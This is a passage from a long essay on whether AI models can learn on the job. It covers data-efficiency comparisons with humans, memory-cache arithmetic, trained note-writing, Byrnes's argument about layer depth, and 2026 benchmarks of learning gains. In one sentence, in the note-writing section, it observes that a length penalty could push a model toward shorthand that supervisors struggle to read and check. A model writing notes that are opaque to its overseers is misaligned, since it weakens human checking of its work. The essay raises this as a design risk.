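The first premise also has support from people who expect very fast progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* divides the future into three phases. In the first, scaling continues until AI matches humans at AI research. In the second, AI improves very quickly inside data centres. AI becomes expert in thousands of specific fields only in the third phase, by learning from each field's own data.

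### Why coding was easier than shopping

The second premise starts from Patel's question of why models had improved so much more slowly at computer use, which means operating websites and applications as a person would, than at coding. Both are easy to check, since a program can check whether an order went through or whether code passes its tests. He mentions two ordinary reasons, that models see much less image and video data in pre-training and that video fills up the context window faster. He thinks people underrate a third, that a skill has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check.

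To train a model to code, a developer puts a software project with a missing feature in a container, makes a thousand identical copies, and runs an agent in each. All the agents start from the same place, so when some succeed and others fail, the difference must come from what they did, and the training software can reinforce the actions that worked. A thousand agents can't practice this way on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

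Developers can build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other common applications for agents to practise on. This takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects computer use to improve very quickly once AI can write accurate imitations itself. Agents can therefore learn computer use off the job, and the skill was slow to improve because people had to build the imitations first.

Patel's better examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The competitors, judges and voters are outside the data centre, and nobody knows how to write a program that behaves as they do.

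Mowshowitz would get around the problem by breaking long tasks into pieces. Patel's test case is an AI that does a small business's taxes, which includes chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Mowshowitz points out that nearly all the pieces are common, short and easy to check, so a developer can train a model on each one separately. This works for taxes because the rules determine whether each piece is right. A political campaign also consists of pieces, such as speeches and advertisements, but there is no rule for checking whether a speech will win votes.

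Alternatively, the agent can build the simulation itself. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises within those predictions. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two examples. After the equivalent of about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task of thousands of steps, from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training.

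Both systems worked in small worlds with fixed rules, and EfficientZero V2 did terribly where rewards were rare. In Private Eye, a game that requires long exploration, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000. The essay also says that nobody has yet demonstrated a learned simulation general enough for the range of tasks language models do. Winning an election looks much more like Private Eye than like the games EfficientZero V2 won.

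### Learning from a handful of elections

A rough calculation shows how serious the third premise is. Suppose that advertising early raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a campaign adviser who looked only at wins and losses would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.55 \cdot 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

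elections with early advertising, and as many without it. In a good simulator that might take an afternoon. In reality elections are years apart, and no two are alike.

However, the same calculation applies to people. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a US Senate seat in 1948 and later became president. Johnson contested only a handful of elections, so he can't have learned politics from wins and losses alone. He must also have used much richer evidence, such as how a crowd reacted or why a donor changed his mind, and a general understanding of people. The premise therefore rules out learning politics through repeated trials scored by their final result, for people as well as for AI. It doesn't settle whether a model can learn from the richer evidence, much of which is available as text.

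Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then changing a lot in response to that one event. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the outcome themselves. Greenblatt sees this as similar to reinforcement learning, but he thinks AI is worse at judging its own work reliably and at learning much from each event. Both are differences of degree, and he expects them to keep shrinking. Patel had written that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning isn't a deliberate, adaptive process like human learning, but Greenblatt thinks it could be.

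Greenblatt may well be right that the difference is one of degree, but such a difference can still determine whether an agent can do a job. If a person needs three campaigns to become a good adviser and an agent needs three hundred, no single agent will ever become one. The first weakness is the more worrying one, because an agent that trains on its own judgments will learn its own mistakes.

A fleet may not be limited to a few real attempts as a person is, because a thousand instances could advise a thousand campaigns in the same year. This requires that somebody can combine the lessons and that what works in one race still works in the next. Patel compares a model that doesn't learn from deployment to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He says that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to inference and does almost nothing to improve the model,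 even though deployment would reveal the mistakes it makes in the real world.

### Do models need a million times more data?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another essay from June 2026, Patel calculates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference.

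The human figure is reasonable. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an academic's web page, estimates about 105 million words by age four, using assumptions it calls ludicrously high. The figure for models is less certain. A ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens, but the open models listed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* trained on 15 to 40 trillion. Their ratio is roughly 75,000 to 200,000, so "a hundred thousand times" would be easier to defend.

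The estimate also depends greatly on what one counts. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The other essay counts bits instead. It estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, which by age 12 adds up to more than a 40-trillion-token text corpus contains.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data divided by person's |
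|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 15–40 trillion tokens | 75,000–200,000 |
| All senses, to adulthood | about 100 billion tokens | 15–40 trillion tokens | 150–400 |
| Vision, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1/15 |

By the last measure, the child has had 15 times more data than the model. Patel objects to counting the senses because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on the essay, and adds that over 99% of sensory data is visual. If people can lose nearly all of that data without being less intelligent, it can't be the source of their intelligence. Byrnes also notes that anyone who counts a child's vision should count the images in a model's training data too. These objections make language the fairer measure, and leave a gap of around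 100,000 times to explain.

#### Evolution, childhood and brain size

Patel answers the common objection that evolution was our pre-training by arguing that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs at two bits each come to only about 750 megabytes. A frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks that evolution may have supplied a good learning method and good goals, but that each brain must still form its connections during its own lifetime.

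Much of what looks like fast learning in people relies on knowledge they gained in childhood. Patel compares the 20 hours or so in which a teenager learns to drive with the huge amounts of data that self-driving companies use, but the teenager has already had 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what people will do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that shows how much such knowledge contributes. They changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. People's completion times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and they explored almost at random.

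Patel says that even counting the 16 years, a gap of three to four orders of magnitude remains. Byrnes argues more sharply that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive like a person with 30 hours of practice. If one could, Byrnes reasons, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what the self-driving companies did. The essay disputes that it would have been easier, partly because the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer, but agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing.

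A third explanation is that brains are simply bigger, and bigger networks learn more from each example. Patel tests this with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of weights $N$ and its training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The fitted exponents are $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Training compute is proportional to $N \cdot D$, and a developer who divides a fixed amount of it in the best way ends up with $\alpha A / N^{\alpha} = \beta B / D^{\beta}$. The term for model size is then $0.28/0.34 = 0.82$ times the term for data. In an infinitely large model the first of these terms disappears, so the second can grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The data can therefore shrink by a factor of

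$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

and no further. This agrees with Patel's "~10". The saving would be larger for models that developers have deliberately kept small, and the law describes predicting text and not learning a trade. Still, size looks far too weak to account for a factor of a hundred thousand.

Developers also haven't tried very hard to save data. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, going over the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text, but fresh text has usually been cheaper. The essay concludes that these factors together explain most of the gap. Its case is convincing for driving and video games. It is weaker for language, where it relies heavily on sensory data, because blind children learn language without that data.

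#### The wrong loop

The short post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* makes a different criticism. It accepts the number but denies that it matters, because the gap is "measuring the wrong loop". The gap describes how much data it takes to make a model, whereas an employer cares how fast the finished model learns new things. A finished model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming interface after reading its documentation once.

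Patel's experience with essays supports this criticism. The model learned his style from a few rewritten paragraphs, about as many as a human co-writer would need. The problem was that it lost what it had learned when the session ended, and the million-fold figure doesn't measure that.

His best answer is that models still need vast amounts of data after pre-training has given them an education. A person who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But for each professional skill, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. This is still evidence about training, but it does show that adding a new professional skill to a model's weights takes a lot of expert work and practice, even when the model already has broad knowledge.

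Patel doesn't think this inefficiency will stop AI from doing common tasks, since copying spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions. He says the remaining question, how much of each job consists of uncommon tasks, is more about jobs than about AI research. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly argues that fast learning protects human workers only where automating the work would cost more than their wages, and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model or the model can adapt within a session.

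### Learning how to learn

Patel argued in December 2025 that training models in advance on skills such as Excel is either pointless or a sign that human-level AI isn't close. He anticipated the reply that companies need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on without success for most of a century. He added that an automated AI researcher doesn't need to know how consultants make PowerPoint slides, and concluded that companies teach such skills because they expect models to keep learning badly.

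A company might also teach a model to make slides because consultants will pay for that now, whatever the company believes about the future. A bigger problem is that the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which Patel himself describes in his June 2026 essay. He says the companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn new skills within a session. On that view, practising Excel also teaches a model how to learn, so the practice isn't pointless even if the model could later pick up Excel by itself.

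Patel suggests that if training on checkable tasks generalized well enough, a model placed in Texas politics in 1948 would give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning the Senate seat than he could come up with himself. Given $100 million in 2002, the model could build SpaceX. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether the training generalizes this far.

Patel has only weak evidence that skill doesn't carry over from office exercises to founding a company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to handle long ones, and Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because it concerns the amount of text a model has practised with, and developers can train on longer texts. Ilya Sutskever told Patel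 in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That bears more directly on whether skills carry over, but it is an expert's judgment and not a measurement.

People can test the companies' bet before any AI can do something as hard as founding a rocket company. If training on many tasks produces a general ability to learn, each new generation of models should need fewer examples to master an unfamiliar task within a session, even when the task is unlike any in its training. If the gains appear only on tasks that resemble the training environments, Patel is right that the companies are paying for specific skills.

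### A world too big to learn in advance

Patel's argument is about particular jobs, but Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make one that applies to every agent. Their big world hypothesis, which they published in 2024, holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning as its surroundings change.

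More compute doesn't obviously remove the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an agent with more compute can also sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. Every other agent can grow too. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 conference paper, generalizes the claim. Earlier versions imposed a limit on the agent by hand, making it small compared with its surroundings. In the paper's version, the agent is limited because it is part of its environment, so the limit applies however large the agent becomes.

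*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that neural networks trained on different data are converging on the same picture of reality. If that is right, an agent with enough varied training could learn how the world works in general and handle new situations without further learning. It would still have to get local facts some other way, so the two hypotheses disagree mostly about skills.

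The interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulation, and how often they had to correct it after comparing it with real roads. He would rather have the agent learn a simulation from its own experience and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. His example of a skill that nobody can prepare data for is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. People would have to work out how to do it before they could write the training data, whereas a drone that learned from flying could work it out itself. (Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind, so they have a stake in the answer.)

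The big world hypothesis is very probably true, but it isn't enough to establish Sutton's conclusion. A human accountant's brain is also tiny compared with the world. To outperform her, an agent needs only a good enough approximation of her part of the world and some way of taking in what changes there. Sutton doesn't count memory features and in-context learning, because they leave the weights unchanged, but an agent that reads a firm's files before it starts work has also adapted to its part of the world. The hypothesis does rule out an agent that needs no new information after release, but neither Lambert nor Mowshowitz defends that idea.

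Sutton doesn't object to copying, either. He expects people to copy intelligent robots, since anything digital is easy to copy, and so avoid the enormous expense of training each new system from the internet. Each copy would start with everything the original had learned and continue learning.

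## Whether long context and written notes can replace changes to the weights

Sutton's objection to in-context learning shouldn't matter for agents that are trained once and copied, as long as they can still refer to what they have seen. Dario Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might be all models need to learn continually, and others would rely on written notes.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent's invoices, messages and intermediate reasoning come to 100,000 tokens a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, the record would reach 12.5 million tokens. At the rate Epoch AI gives for human thought, 240,000 tokens a day, it would reach 30 million. Today's million-token windows hold about two weeks of work at 100,000 tokens a day, but with a large enough window, the agent would begin its seventh month with every correction its supervisor had typed still in context.

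### The memory that six months would take

For every token in the context, each layer of the network stores keys and values, which are lists of numbers. To generate a new token, the model compares it with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then draws on their values. Several "heads" do this in parallel. The key-value cache therefore takes up, for each token,

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

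where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB}$$

per token, and 12.5 million tokens need about 4.1 TB. Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions, and its weights take up only about 140 GB at the same precision. One agent's six months would fill 29 times as much memory as the model itself, or the memory of about 20 GPUs with 200 GB each.

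Relying on long context reduces the advantage of copying, because a thousand agents that share one set of weights still need a thousand caches if their histories all differ. Only agents with some history in common, such as those at the same firm, can share the part of the cache that covers it.

Developers can reduce every factor in the formula, and the example already includes one reduction. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the cache would be 33 TB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the cache, and some designs store keys and values in compressed form. Other designs limit most layers to the last few thousand tokens. If just 10 of the 80 layers keep the full history, at one byte per number, the six-month cache shrinks to about 256 GB, but fewer layers can then use information from five months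 ago.

Some newer designs eliminate the growing cache. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on memory in language models, describes two from the same Google Research team, Titans and Hope. Titans applies ordinary attention only to the current stretch of text and keeps older material in a small extra network of fixed size. It stores surprising input by slightly adjusting that network's weights. On BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through very long texts, a fine-tuned Titans model stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens, and Hope did so at 10 million. But the experiments were small, with the largest Titans model having 760 million weights. Ordinary transformers (the standard type of language model) also still beat Hope at finding one particular detail in a long text, which is a large part of bookkeeping.

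Both designs reduce memory use by changing weights while the model is in use. These changes work like a context window if the software discards them after the session, but they are weight updates after release if it keeps them. So the most memory-efficient way to hold a very long record may be a step toward agents that learn by changing their weights.

A larger context window also doesn't guarantee that a model can use everything in it. In another experiment the essay describes, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost their ability to translate Manchu after they were given Kalamang. Adding Hope's memory system, which updates some weights often and others rarely, restored almost all of that ability.

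### Training a model to write useful notes

Notes take up much less space than a full record. A thousand tokens of notes use a third of a gigabyte in the example model's cache, and nothing until the software loads them. The essay that proposed filling half a context window with notes and waiting for the next model divides notes into two kinds. Short memories, such as which language the firm uses, always stay in the context window. Detailed documentation stays on disk, and the memories include its location.

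Writing such notes is hard because the agent has to identify what it knows that a fresh instance doesn't, which requires separating what it learned in the session from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the fresh instance will respond to the note. Models can also misuse notes when they read them. According to the essay, one model, Kimi K2.5, brings up its notes in conversations where they are irrelevant.

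Reinforcement learning could in principle train both skills. In the essay's sketch, a model does a task and writes notes, and then fresh instances with those notes do further tasks. The training software doesn't reward the model until it has scored the whole series. A simple version of the reward is

$$R = s_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_n - \lambda m$$

where $s_0$ is the score on the first task, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of the later instances, $m$ is the length of the notes and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. A note now earns a reward only if it helps somebody else. If the later instances may also edit the notes, the same reward trains the model to remove mistakes and outdated entries.

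The method depends heavily on the choice of later tasks. If they were all identical to the first, the best note would be the solution. The author guesses that about 89% should resemble the first task, 10% should be unrelated and 1% should be identical. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The length penalty keeps the notes from filling the context window, but it might also push the model towards a dense shorthand that a supervisor would have trouble reading and checking. The author hasn't tried the method. It would probably take a lot of compute, because each reward requires running a whole series of tasks.

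Researchers have built systems that do parts of this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, which trains agents to branch off for a subtask and then replace its steps with a short summary, so they need only about a tenth of the active context. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), two agents called the Reasoner and the Challenger each build a file of skills from an unfamiliar text, without outside feedback or any change to the weights. The model that does the actual tasks receives only the Reasoner's file, a short text document.

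### Byrnes's argument about new concepts

All these methods assume that a fresh instance can understand the notes in its context. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks this assumption fails for subjects that are new to the model. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge, by which he means new ways of thinking about a subject. He argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years it takes a 15-year-old to become a world expert.

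In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text. After training, they freeze the model's weights and put a stack of linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

His reason is that the concepts build on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix, for example, is a vector that the matrix only rescales when multiplying it. Understanding that requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what matrices and vectors are. To a reader who lacks the earlier concepts, most sentences in the textbook are what Byrnes calls gobbledygook. A human student gets past this because her brain changes as she studies. After a few weeks, she is familiar with matrices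 and the sentence about eigenvectors makes sense. If she could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to spend weeks learning.

A frozen model can't change in this way, and its structure limits what it can do instead. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but information never moves back down the stack. A result from layer 7 at token 12 can't reach layer 4 at token 72. If it takes 20 layers to make sense of matrices, only the layers above those can use the result, at that token and every later one. A model with 80 layers therefore has to fit any series of concepts that build on one another into those 80 layers, however long the context is.

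Byrnes makes a related argument that models can't learn how to learn by imitating learners. In his example, developers train a transformer to imitate another program as it learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue playing. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving beyond the play it was trained on. The other program improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of those changes with fixed weights. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

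One commenter on Byrnes's essay offered a counterexample, an agent trained on recordings of another agent's learning that seemed to have surpassed its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the graph stopped before the teacher had finished improving, and that the student had seen the rest in its training data. The commenter agreed that this was probably right. The two didn't resolve the commenter's other example, OmniRL, a similar system that was trained only on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to quite different ones, though it did no better than good conventional agents.

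### How far the replies get

One reply to the linear algebra argument is that models don't have to understand everything in a single pass through the layers. A model can reason about what a matrix is and write down the result, which then enters the bottom layer as part of the context. A thousand tokens of reasoning give an 80-layer model up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. Byrnes's main critic in the discussion argued that this removes the limit on depth.

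Byrnes answers that the model's own explanation only adds more pages to textbooks that already explain matrices. For every new token, the model still has to get from the unfamiliar text to a useful next word in one pass. He claims that no possible text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass.

The critic agrees that this claim, if true, would rule out learning linear algebra from context, but doubts that it is true. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its early layers, for instance by using analogies to things it already knows. The model could write several explanations and switch to another if one didn't work. The critic admits that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, and is slightly less confident by the end of the exchange.

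Byrnes's argument needs a very strong claim that the structure of the network doesn't establish. Nobody has measured how many layers a model needs to understand a new concept when it is explained as well as possible. A model with 80 layers could build many new concepts on top of one another if each took two layers, but not if each took 30.

The critic also argued that the cache can replace changes to the weights, since both consist of stored numbers that affect how the model processes the next token. After the model reads a good explanation of matrices, the cached results at the final full stop could hold a compact representation of the idea, which the model could use when processing later tokens. Another commenter offered informal evidence that reading changes what a model can do, reporting that Claude learned book-length material as well as a person when it read the text from beginning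 to end, but did far worse when it only had the book available to consult.

However, the limit on layers also applies to the cache. Another commenter pointed out that the richest results are in the cache of the highest layers, which only the high layers can read when the model processes later tokens. Only the token that the software picked passes from the top layer back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, whereas a single layer in Llama 3 70B outputs 8,192 numbers. The critic accepted this description and said only that models might manage despite the bottleneck.

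Other designs could widen it, for example by letting the first layer read the last layer's output for the previous token. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough changing state could in principle imitate another network's learning, but he doesn't believe anyone could train one to do so in practice, or run it at a reasonable cost. His claim then depends on a judgment about what training can produce rather than on the argument about layers.

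Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, AI research may not need anything comparable. The critic points out that statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and that many easy improvements to AI require few new ones. Frozen models might therefore automate AI research and discover better ways of learning in the process. The critic wasn't sure whether Byrnes disagreed, and their exchange ends without an answer. Byrnes warns readers of his essay not to infer that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

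Something similar may be true of ordinary jobs. Another participant said that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out a model that could do eight hours of expert programming in an unfamiliar codebase, which surely involves some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. If he is right, his limit hardly affects most of what a bookkeeping agent picks up at a firm. The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction, testing whether models can use the reasoning abilities they already have to apply new knowledge from a text. A supplier's new payment terms are new information about familiar concepts, but an experienced bookkeeper's hunch is harder to classify because nobody can say what concepts it consists of.

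### Models that have never seen the subject

Byrnes writes that nobody has run his experiment, but some researchers have come close to it with models trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such models, the largest with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. Python should be as foreign to them as matrices would be to Byrnes's model. The team put a few randomly chosen Python functions in each model's context and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. They gave the same test to modern counterparts that had the same architecture but were trained on web text.

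The old-text models did far worse than their twins, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or slightly modified examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

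Byrnes would predict this, but so would almost anyone, given how weak these models are. They were given a handful of functions and no Python manual. Much of their training text also came from faulty machine transcriptions of old books. In the team's experiments, training on raw machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. The few successes aren't clean evidence against Byrnes either. The largest model can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so later text must have slipped into its training data.

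In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their training text for such leaks, removing library stamps and other modern additions. Their model has 7.24 billion weights but correctly answered only 43.3% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many weights, correctly answered 50.8%. The 1913 model's context window of 8,192 tokens is also far too short to hold a textbook.

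Linear algebra would need an even earlier date, because Arthur Cayley was already developing the idea of the matrix in the nineteenth century. Luo and colleagues also tested a small model trained on English text from 1800 to 1875, and its score of 30.3% was barely better than guessing among four answers. Removing a subject from modern text, as Byrnes imagines, would therefore be a better test than choosing an early date, if the developers could find every trace of that subject.

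*Nothing from Something* (2026) withheld a single concept, zero, while training small GPT-2-style models on arithmetic, then tested them on problems that required it. The models struggled, but training them on ordinary language beforehand helped. The experiment is harder than Byrnes's in one respect, because the models had to come up with the missing concept without a textbook to explain it.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for learning from context. It describes a model trained only on artificial sequences with some hidden structure, and on no real text. When the model reads Wikipedia in any of six languages, its predictions keep improving as the context grows to a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, even though its weights stay fixed. It also learns from its context to count, including carrying digits, and to add approximately. A frozen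 network can evidently learn a great deal from text it was never trained on. Even with a million bytes of context, though, the model predicts text less well than ordinary language models. A model can also get better at predicting text by learning spelling and grammar, without learning concepts that build on one another.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, argue on theoretical grounds that in-context learning can handle a long task absent from pre-training if some plan divides it into subtasks that pre-training did cover. Multiplying matrices would qualify, since it consists of multiplying and adding ordinary numbers. It is much less clear that extending linear algebra can be divided this way, and the theory doesn't cover how a model would find the plan.

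Tests of newer models suggest that they have more trouble using new concepts than forming them. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that openly available models can encode new meanings defined in the context but struggle to apply them. Even the best commercial reasoning models available in February 2026 were unreliable on one of the tasks. The results don't quite fit Byrnes's account, because the models do represent some of the new material internally. But the models' trouble using that material is a problem for his critic, whose argument requires them to build on such representations repeatedly.

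Changing the weights seems to help with unfamiliar material. According to MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, temporary weight updates made models up to six times as accurate as in-context learning alone did on very hard problems such as IQ puzzles. The gains were largest for structured patterns and completely unfamiliar types of data. But an IQ puzzle is much smaller than a textbook, and solving one doesn't require a long series of concepts that build on each other.

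## Do current agents get better with practice?

Most AI benchmarks can't show whether agents that rely on context and notes improve with experience, because researchers start the model fresh on each task and average the scores. Asawa (2026), a PhD student at UC Berkeley, compares this in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* to restarting your life every time you do something. In 2026, several groups built tests that let agents keep what they had learned.

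### Telling practice from talent

An agent's high score may reflect only the ability it started with, and a rising score doesn't prove that it learned. If a bookkeeping agent files 40% of invoices correctly in its first week and 60% in its tenth, the invoices in week ten may have been easier.

Researchers can check whether an agent improves with practice by running it twice on the same problems. In the first run, the agent keeps its context or notes from problem to problem. In the second, they reset it before each problem. The learning gain is the first run's score minus the second's. Easy problems raise both scores, so they don't inflate the gain.

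Gains in this form are hard to compare across systems, because an agent that starts at 90% can improve by only 10 points. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score with or without earlier experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. A rise from 90% to 95% now counts as much as a rise from 10% to 55%, since each is half of the largest possible rise. Richard Hake used a measure of this kind in 1998 to compare physics courses.

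For example, the team ran Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a series of database questions with a maximum score of 1. It averaged 0.5513 with earlier experience and 0.2050 without:

$$\hat g = \frac{0.5513 - 0.2050}{1 - 0.2050} = \frac{0.3463}{0.7950} \approx 43.6\%$$

With experience, the agent achieved 43.6% of the improvement available to it, but its score was still only slightly above half the maximum.

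### Six tasks with something to discover

Solving one problem in a series may not help with the next, as in Asawa's example of questions from AIME, a maths competition. Continual Learning Bench instead has six tasks, each with a hidden structure that a model couldn't have known from training but can learn from earlier problems. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task. Conditions also change during a task, as in poker, where the opponent changes its style of play four times.

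The team tested 12 combinations of model and memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window was the best overall and also the simplest. It captured 25.4% of the available gain. The table breaks this figure down by task, based on the formula above and the team's published totals.

| Task | What experience reveals | Problems | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | how demand grows by product and city | 12 | 71% |
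| Querying a database | where and how it stores the data | 40 | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 90 | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | the layout and habits of two codebases | 19 | 23% |
| Estimating survival from a disease | which factors matter across five studies | 20 | 7% |
| Playing poker | each opponent's fixed habits | 120 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the overall result, and without it the average gain falls to 16%. The fictional retailer supplies only the past year's sales from one shop and discards older records. An agent that has saved the earlier files can fit its forecast to several years of data, but after a reset the same agent has only one year. Saving useful files is part of doing a job well, but it is a modest kind of learning.

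Agents improved least when they had to infer something from scattered evidence. Experts judged the disease task learnable, but none of the systems worked out its structure, and spurious correlations seemed to mislead them. Sonnet's gain at poker was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits Byrnes's distinction between keeping track of information and building knowledge, though six tasks are too few to confirm it.

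Poker scores can also be misleading. Sonnet with full context won about 340 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands, more than twice as many as any system with a different model. But it won about 317 when it started every hand without any experience, so nearly all of its lead came from starting ability. Memory of earlier hands cut Gemini 3 Flash's winnings by about half, from about 197 big blinds to 95.

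#### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. They tested three such systems. Mem0 extracts facts from the agent's work and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem, and a notepad lets the model write its own notes. The team ran Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4, so Sonnet's lead over them may come partly from the model. The fairer comparison is between systems that use the same model:

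| Model | Memory | Share of available gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |

Full context did better than the notepad with both models, but only matched Mem0. Sonnet with full context came first overall because it had no bad results, though it didn't have the largest gain on any single task.

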